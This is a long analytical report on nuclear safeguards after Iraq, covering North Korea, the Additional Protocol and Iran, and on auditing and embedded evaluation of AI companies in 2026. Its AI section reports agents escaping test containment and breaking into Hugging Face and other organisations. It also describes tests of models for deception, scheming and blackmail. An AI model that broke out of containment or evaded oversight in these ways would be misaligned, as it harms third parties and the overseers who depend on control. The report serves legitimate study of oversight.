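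UNSCOM never confirmed what Iraq said it had destroyed by itself, so New Lines overstates the record when it claims that inspectors had overseen the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons by 1997. In March 2003, governments that feared chemical or biological weapons knew that UNMOVIC had found none, but they had no finding that Iraq had disarmed. The charge that governments ignored the inspectors is much stronger on nuclear weapons, because the IAEA had a coherent account of the old programme, had carried out fresh inspections at the suspected sites, and had disproved the main new allegations before the war began.

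## How did nuclear safeguards change after Iraq?

After the discoveries in Iraq, most IAEA members wanted the Agency to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. They first had to decide whether it already had the right to look for undeclared material or needed a new agreement to do so.

### Did the Agency already have the right to look?

The text of INFCIRC/153 suggests that the IAEA's authority already extended to undeclared material. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, provides for special inspections, and lets the Board act if the Agency cannot verify that material "required to be safeguarded" has stayed out of weapons. That includes material the state should have declared but did not.

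A few governments still argue that the duty to check that declarations are complete comes only from the later Additional Protocol, and that the Agency may follow up signs of undeclared work but may not look for them. The second argument is weak, because someone has to look before there are signs to follow up. A subtler objection is that safeguards cover only material in "peaceful" activities, which would exclude uranium in a secret bomb programme. But that reading would let a state escape inspection by breaking the treaty. The negotiators chose the word "peaceful" because the NPT permits some military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors.

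The Board's decisions also count against the objectors. In September 1991 it asked for verification of the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's nuclear inventory. South Africa had just joined the NPT and, according to Kelley, declared a large, previously unreported stock of HEU. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities was under safeguards. *The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'* (van Moyland, 1996) reports that the Board also reconfirmed the right to special inspections that year and accepted that the Agency could use information from any source, including governments. Nobody had yet proposed giving the Agency new legal powers, so its right to check completeness cannot depend on the Protocol.

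Blix told the Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly. He concluded that inspectors needed better leads, whereas US officials in 1981 had cited the same difficulty as a reason not to search at all. Blix accepted that some governments would offer information with ulterior motives, but he thought refusing all of it would be a worse mistake.

Kelley thinks the Agency has "forfeited" its right to special inspections by not using it. Kelley counts two exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Romania's new government had reported that the old regime secretly reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in 1985, and it invited the inspectors in. North Korea was therefore the only state on which the Agency tried to force a special inspection.

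The Agency has instead relied on "transparency visits", informal visits that both sides can describe as voluntary. Kelley made one to Syria in 2004 and settled an American accusation without a public dispute. Such visits suit a state that wants to clear its name, but a state with something to hide can decline. Kelley's word "forfeited" is too strong legally, because the Board has confirmed the right to special inspections and never withdrawn it. The word is more convincing as a prediction of how the Agency will behave, because after North Korea any request for a special inspection looks like an accusation.

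### The test in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but inspections there began only in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside its glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material. Handling plutonium leaves particles too small to see, and cleaning rarely removes them all.

These particles can show when somebody separated the plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock restarts with each separation. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the age in years is

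t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R).

A ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium is about one year old, and 0.16 means about three. Plutonium from a single campaign should all be the same age, but the North Korean samples pointed to several campaigns. American satellite pictures added to the suspicion. Van Moyland writes that they indicated a two-storey building had been reduced to one storey.

The Agency asked to visit two undeclared sites where it thought North Korea stored waste from reprocessing. Samples of that waste could have shown whether North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. On 25 February 1993 the Board called access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board reported the country to the Security Council for non-compliance.

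North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994 (Wikipedia, *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*). A deal with the United States that October froze its plutonium plants for some years, but North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Inspectors had caught the false declaration within about a year, a large improvement on Iraq. But they were working at a nuclear complex they could already enter, and they found the waste sites with American help, so the case provides little evidence about whether the Agency could have found a secret plant on its own. Detection also did not stop the programme. In the earlier deterrence calculation, *d* was high but *L*, the loss from exposure, was too low.

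### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the IAEA began a wider review, named Programme 93+2 because it was meant to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. In March 1995 the Board split the proposals into two parts. Part I contained measures the Agency could take under existing agreements, and Part II contained measures for which it wanted new legal authority.

| | Part I, approved in June 1995 | Part II, as proposed in 1996 |
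|---|---|---|
| Information | Past nuclear activities, closed facilities, prompt design information | All buildings on nuclear sites, fuel-cycle research, mines, manufacture and trade of nuclear equipment |
| Access | No-notice inspections at agreed strategic points | Anywhere on a nuclear site, closed facilities, research and manufacturing sites |
| Environmental sampling | Wherever inspectors already had access | Wherever they gained new access, and elsewhere in the country |
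| Practical help | Remote cameras, encrypted data links, long-term visas | Simpler approval of inspectors, direct links to Vienna |

Asking states for design information earlier closed a gap that Iraq could have used. Under the old arrangements, a state had to describe a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iraq could therefore have argued that it did not yet have to declare Sharqat, its unfinished second calutron plant. Under the rule the Board adopted in 1992, a state should report a facility as soon as it decides to build it, so an undeclared building site is a warning sign years before any uranium arrives.

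Environmental sampling became routine, although contamination had produced false results when it was first used in Iraq. To prevent such contamination, the Agency opened a clean laboratory at Seibersdorf. Analysts there and at outside laboratories do not know which country a sample comes from. Inspectors also take baseline samples so that they can later tell new traces from old ones. Kelley considers the sampling procedure developed after Iraq a model for other inspections.

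Satellite images can also disprove a tip. In 2002, when Iraq was keeping inspectors out, informants claimed that it had replaced the generators in an underground power station near Mosul with nuclear equipment. The station pumped cold water from the bottom of a reservoir up to a hilltop pool at night, then let it run back through turbines. The Action Team obtained a thermal satellite image in which the hilltop pool was as cold as the water leaving the turbines, while the reservoir's surface was hot from the summer sun. The station was evidently still pumping cold water up the hill, so it was still working as a power station.

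Part II met more resistance. Sixty-five states attended the first negotiating session in July 1996, and van Moyland names Germany and Japan as the main sceptics. Their companies feared losing commercial secrets, especially at places with no nuclear material. Germany also said that its constitution restricted searches of private property. Negotiators dropped a proposal for access to buildings near nuclear sites.

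Cost was another concern. The Agency's budget had not grown since 1985, and countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan, Germany and Canada, already received many inspections. Supporters offered these countries fewer routine visits in return for more surprise inspections and wider access. This was a reasonable bargain for a country like Japan, since the extra access would make each remaining visit more informative.

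### What the Additional Protocol allows

The IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Each state that adopts it signs a separate protocol that supplements its existing safeguards agreement. In a 2021 resolution quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, IAEA members described signing a protocol as "the sovereign decision of any State", but a protocol is legally binding once in force.

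According to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), a state must report its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture and export of sensitive nuclear technology. It must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so that it cannot learn of an inspection in advance from a visa application.

Inspectors' new rights, called complementary access, vary by type of place. They can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site without evidence of wrongdoing. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough if they are already there for an inspection. At research laboratories and factories that have no nuclear material, they may ask for access only to resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's declaration, and the state first gets a chance to explain. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any specific location. Sampling across a wide area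 still needs the Board's approval.

Months before the final text, van Moyland warned against making inspectors give reasons for visiting places without nuclear material. She thought this would make such visits resemble special inspections and invite arguments over whether the reasons were good enough. The negotiators accepted the requirement anyway, although inspectors only have to point to an unexplained inconsistency, which is easier than proving a violation.

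Under the Protocol, a state can ask for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits, to protect commercial secrets or sensitive weapons-related information, or for safety and security. A company that makes centrifuges might cover a rotor whose design is secret and ban cameras, but let inspectors enter the workshop, count the machines and take swipe samples. The limits must not prevent inspectors from getting credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material. If inspectors can't answer a question because the rotor is covered, the state has to help them answer it another way.

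These powers would have made the most difference at Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have asked to see the secret buildings during a routine visit. Tarmiya would still have been difficult because Iraq called it a transformer factory, so the Agency would have needed a lead before taking samples there.

Reports on manufacturing have a similar weakness. Kelley recounts that investigators in Libya discovered that a company in Malaysia had been making centrifuge parts. Safeguards had not detected this production because the parts contained no nuclear material and Malaysia had no known nuclear programme. Customs officers in Malaysia were not trained to recognise centrifuge parts made of ordinary metal.

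### From checking sites to judging a whole state

The Agency now assesses each state as a whole rather than each facility separately. It compares what the state declares with what inspectors find and with other information, including satellite images, scientific papers, trade records and intelligence from other governments. Analysts also work out the ways the state could make bomb material and what traces each would leave.

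Suppose a state declares no enrichment work, but one of its companies imports maraging steel and a swipe from one of its laboratories contains enriched uranium. The steel might be for rockets, and the uranium might have come with imported fuel. But together they justify asking the state to explain, and its answer gives inspectors something specific to check. In the 1980s the Agency had no system for putting such clues together.

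For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol, the IAEA can use this work to draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. Like the IAEA's findings on Iraq, this conclusion is a judgement based on a search and gives no absolute assurance. For a state without a Protocol, the IAEA normally concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

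According to Kelley, the Agency took almost two decades to reach the broader conclusion for South Africa, even though the country cooperated well. By June 2026 the Agency had reached it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

### Who has accepted the Protocol?

In June 2025, 144 states had Protocols in force, and 138 of them also had comprehensive safeguards agreements (IAEA, 2025). Guinea and Somalia have since brought both into force, raising the totals to 146 states with Protocols and 140 with both. The other six states with Protocols are the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose versions differ considerably from the model.

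At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many have little nuclear activity. The more important ones include Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Algeria signed a Protocol in 2018 but, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

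Some states refuse in protest at unequal treatment. Brazil has said it will not accept more obligations while the nuclear-weapon states fail to disarm, and Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the NPT. These grievances are real, but the refusals leave the Agency with the fewest tools in several of the countries about which other governments most want reassurance.

### How the Agency lost track of Iran's uranium

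Iran used to apply the Protocol without having ratified it. Iran told the Agency that it would stop on 23 February 2021, according to ABC 17 News. Its comprehensive agreement remained in force, and inspectors continued to check its declared uranium.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations. That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning, and the visit never took place. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the attacks lasted until 24 June (IAEA, 2026). The Agency stopped its verification work and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June.

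*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (Tabnak, 2026), the text of the Agency's latest report as published by an Iranian outlet, describes what followed. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. In September Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by 19 November, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the Board demanded more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

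The Agency's last figure for Iran's most sensitive stock is an estimate for 13 June 2025: 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it amounted to

(440.9 × 0.60) / 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

The Agency therefore has an opening inventory for a material balance but no later records or closing measurement. By November 2026, it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months, although its traditional goal is to check such material every month.

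Diplomacy has not restored access. Fighting resumed on 28 February 2026. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site, supervised by the IAEA. JNS's *Grossi* (2026) reports that the Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said "Intentions are not enough" and insisted that supervision required inspection. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant that month.

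In its report of 13 November 2026, the Agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The material may be buried under bombed buildings, so this finding does not mean that Iran has diverted any. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the Agency is also "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) adds that the Agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

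Iran cites security as a reason for refusing access and also objects to an American reward offer for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The security concern is understandable after two rounds of attacks, and the Agency calls the situation unprecedented. But that concern does not fully explain why Iran has not even sent the Agency a report on its declared material and facilities, apart from those at Bushehr. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

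## How much of what AI companies report about themselves is independently checked?

The IAEA can point to gaps in Iran's reports because a safeguards agreement sets out what Iran must declare. The companies that build the most capable AI models have far more freedom over what they report. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, decide most of what the public learns about the dangers of their models, and they usually choose the outsiders who check that information.

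### What the companies publish

A company's declaration about a new model is mainly its system card, a document that describes what the model can do and how the company tested it. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if they find one. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the risks from its models are under control. The companies write all these documents themselves.

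Outsiders test some of what goes into AI companies' reports. In its answers to a survey by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as outside testers. OpenAI asked outside groups to examine whether its GPT-5 model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, help plan laboratory work or attack computers. These tests were in addition to the ones OpenAI's own safety framework calls for.

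*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this kind of testing as of December 2025 and found that most testers had the same access to a model as any member of the public. They worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested, what they tested and what they published. Some system cards did not name them. Few testers examined how a company made its safety decisions. Companies often updated a model without asking anyone to test it again.

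METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has gone further than most in checking what companies report. In early 2026 Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, which it expected Anthropic to publish without substantive changes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report, on AI's contribution to AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample, questions and framing were too weak to show much about risk.

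Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let METR test internal models for a joint risk report and read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over the report.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) from several companies got into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to contain them.

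| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | 16 July for the break-in, later in July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations | From April | July, after Anthropic searched its records | 30 July | Anthropic |
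| OpenAI's models went beyond the limits of tests run by outside partners | "Recent", in OpenAI's words | After two partners identified the incidents | 4 August | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's incident report and press coverage in August, and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's coverage in July. OpenAI itself described the third group of incidents (OpenAI, 2026). Other incidents are harder to date. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among a "wave of admissions" that followed the Hugging Face case, and Meta disclosed an incident by early August.

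Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. The Hugging Face break-in is a partial exception, because Hugging Face noticed and announced it before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. But outsiders learned only from OpenAI that its agents were responsible.

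Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence in favour of self-reporting. The company searched its old records because of what had happened at OpenAI, found break-ins that it had missed for up to three months, and published its findings. Iraq rarely volunteered such information before 1995. But nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the search had found everything.

Both companies also failed at first to recognise what their own models had done. Iraq's leaders knew about Tarmiya and left it out of their declaration, whereas an AI company can leave out a break-in in good faith because it hasn't noticed it. Inspectors would therefore have to check how well a company monitors its models as well as whether it tells the truth about them.

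The table can't show how many incidents stayed secret. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, and the 80 may include minor cases. But if the figure is even roughly right, the public had heard about only a small part of the incidents in OpenAI's records.

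Outside testers helped find some of the incidents but also helped cause some. ITPro has traced the faulty test set-ups behind incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to the outside testing firm Irregular.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site, later extended to six. The AI agents involved had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, by METR's count, so the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents. They considered these agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their analyses were often wrong or overconfident. Still, the investigators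 gave the public an account of the attack that OpenAI had not written.

### What would a proper audit look like?

In January, before any of these incidents became public, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more thorough check, the frontier AI audit. ("Frontier" models are those no more than about a year behind the best.) Independent experts would use non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would also judge its practices against outside standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

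Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face agents did. They would need to inspect the inside of the models and the training process, learn how the company allocates its computing capacity, read records of its decisions and interview its staff. Their conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, because a company can alter a model within days of an audit and findings about the old version may soon be misleading.

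Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What auditors do | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assess a particular system | The best existing practice, proposed as a minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
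| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Iraq would probably have passed the equivalent of AAL-1 in the 1980s, because inspectors checked what it showed them and found it correct. AAL-4 requires auditors to rule out deception, which the IAEA has never claimed to do, even in Iraq after 1991. An AI auditor may have some advantages, such as complete computer logs, but it is hard to see how it could rule out deception altogether.

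Brundage and colleagues propose rules to keep AI auditors independent, because company audits have failed before. Auditors missed or tolerated fraud at Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues blame this partly on audit firms' reliance on a few large clients. They want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties, to work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for other ways to pay auditors, and for a body with government-approved standards that could strip bad auditors of their accreditation.

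The paper proposes leaving most auditing to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Many co-authors have an interest in this conclusion. Three work for METR, and others work for Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now assess AI companies. But the paper discloses these affiliations, and financial auditing already works this way, with governments setting the rules and private firms doing the checking.

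### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go beyond occasional reviews by bringing in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to work inside a company. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Anthropic offered them desks, badges, access to training and safety procedures, and the right to publish key findings without its editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a matching pledge.

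On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a bad audit would have no legal consequences.

The companies then had to negotiate terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

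Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the most generous so far. Six METR employees have offices, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models (Reuters, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing what they cover.

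According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and grants from public bodies. It still needs Anthropic's permission to examine Claude from the inside. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful even if the company doesn't pay it, though METR's blunt review in May suggests that this hasn't stopped it from speaking frankly.

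Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. The others have weaker rights. Evaluators in the middle tier see more than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

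The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in September, was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent and own no shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it has a clear commercial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

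Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for access and reporting, and no settled way to fund the work.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their tasks at OpenAI are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

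| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, with a second study not yet agreed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to approved staff |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
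| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

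Altman had promised "employee-like access", but critics pointed out that the assessors have less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

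According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. But OpenAI chose the questions for its own examination. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, makes a similar complaint.

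The rules on interviews are the most worrying part. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because readers will at least know where Apollo could not look, but it does little for an employee who is afraid to speak.

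### Can employees talk?

In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors. Nobody has published enough evidence to settle who is right, but staff could reasonably become more cautious either way.

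California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who could safely report a danger to the attorney general may be taking a risk by telling METR the same thing, unless the employer has allowed it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague.

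### Who could force a company to accept an audit?

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Brundage and colleagues find that the EU's code of practice for such models covers misuse and unintended behaviour fully, while the laws in California and New York cover them only in part.

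Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield think licensing would also create a market for this work, so that more experts could make a living outside the companies. It might, but licensing alone doesn't remove the problem that ruined Enron's audits, which is that a verifier has a reason to be lenient when the company it checks chooses and pays it.

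### Is it worth letting outsiders in?

AI companies' main objection is that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable because the same few organisations assess several competitors. The companies have discussed having their own staff watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic has walled off METR's embedded team from the rest of METR. But one of Reuters' sources points out that a fact can be both a trade secret and essential for judging a risk.

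Other critics doubt that the tests are good enough. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that many tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) relied on anecdotes and lacked proper controls. In one test, researchers got a model to attempt blackmail by closing off its other options one by one. They replied that extreme tests show what a model can do, and that they never claimed it would behave this way in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model will behave elsewhere.

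This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an auditor to certify that a model is safe. It matters less for simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, or how long it took to notice that its agents had escaped. Evaluators can answer those from records and interviews, much as IAEA inspectors compare ledgers with shipping papers. After the summer of 2026, this work may be more useful than testing whether a model can be provoked into blackmail.

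Then there is the question of numbers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If METR's six worked full time at Anthropic for 220 days a year, they would put in

6 × 220 = 1,320 person-days a year,

more than twice Kelley's rough figure of 600 a year for the nuclear inspectors in Iraq. So six people is not an absurdly small team by the standards of past inspections. Krell's better point is about volume. An AI company produces records far faster than six people can read them, so they will have to sample, and whoever controls the sample controls a good deal of the result.

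Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks because outsiders can't follow the risks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a regulator sends examiners to a bank, which can't pick friendlier ones or ask them to leave, while AI companies invited their evaluators in and could decline to renew the arrangement. Ough notes that OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. He suggests that Amodei's plan may last longer because it could help the companies avoid legislation. That would give them a reason to continue only while they think legislation is likely.

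## How could declared AI training be checked and undeclared training be found?

METR's team works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need a way to check that the others were keeping their word that did not depend on an invitation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China already require developers to report on their systems, but that these reports do not replace outside verification. Researchers have begun to work out how such verification could operate, drawing heavily on nuclear safeguards but surprisingly little on the Iraq inspections.

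### What AI researchers have taken from Iraq

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asks why the original safeguards agreements left a gap that Iraq could use. He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. He collects four explanations from nuclear experts, who offer little evidence for them. According to these experts, negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. The experts said negotiators also thought that most states could not master the whole fuel cycle, that governments would never accept far-reaching access, and that the IAEA had no good way to search. Baker thinks that Iraq proved the first assumption wrong and that the others were true at the time but did not stay true.

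Baker concludes that AI verification should start early, with an incomplete system whose powers can be expanded quickly once governments want more. The reforms after Iraq support this. The IAEA soon adopted the changes that its members could approve by majority vote, but changes that each state had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. Baker also takes comfort that safeguards with an Additional Protocol have had no known major failure, but he knows of no state that has tried to build a secret fuel-cycle plant while under a Protocol, so this record is weaker evidence than it seems.

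*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements, but Iraq is not among its cases. It uses Iran to illustrate the IAEA and the Soviet Union to warn about self-reporting. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people on biological weapons in breach of a treaty, and the outside world learned its scale only from defectors. That treaty had no inspectors, so the case shows the danger of having no verification. Iraq shows that regular inspections can also fail if they cover only what a state declares, a lesson the paper does not draw.

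*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) mentions that the IAEA's methods improved after Iraq, but is sceptical about copying them. Inspectors can measure nuclear material, but no equivalent measurement exists for what an AI model can do. Most verification proposals therefore check the computers instead.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The chips are physical objects, so governments can count and control them more easily than data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone with a large cluster of AI chips should declare the cluster and what it computes. Inspectors would check that these declarations are correct and complete, the two tests the IAEA applies to a state's declarations. Each test has two parts. The nuclear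 parallels in the table are inferences and only approximate.

| What inspectors must establish | How someone might cheat | Nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|
| The owner really ran the computation it declared | Invent the records of a training run | A false reactor power history |
| The declared model, data and code obey the rules | Declare a model openly and hope nobody notices that it lacks an approval | Declared enrichment above an agreed limit |
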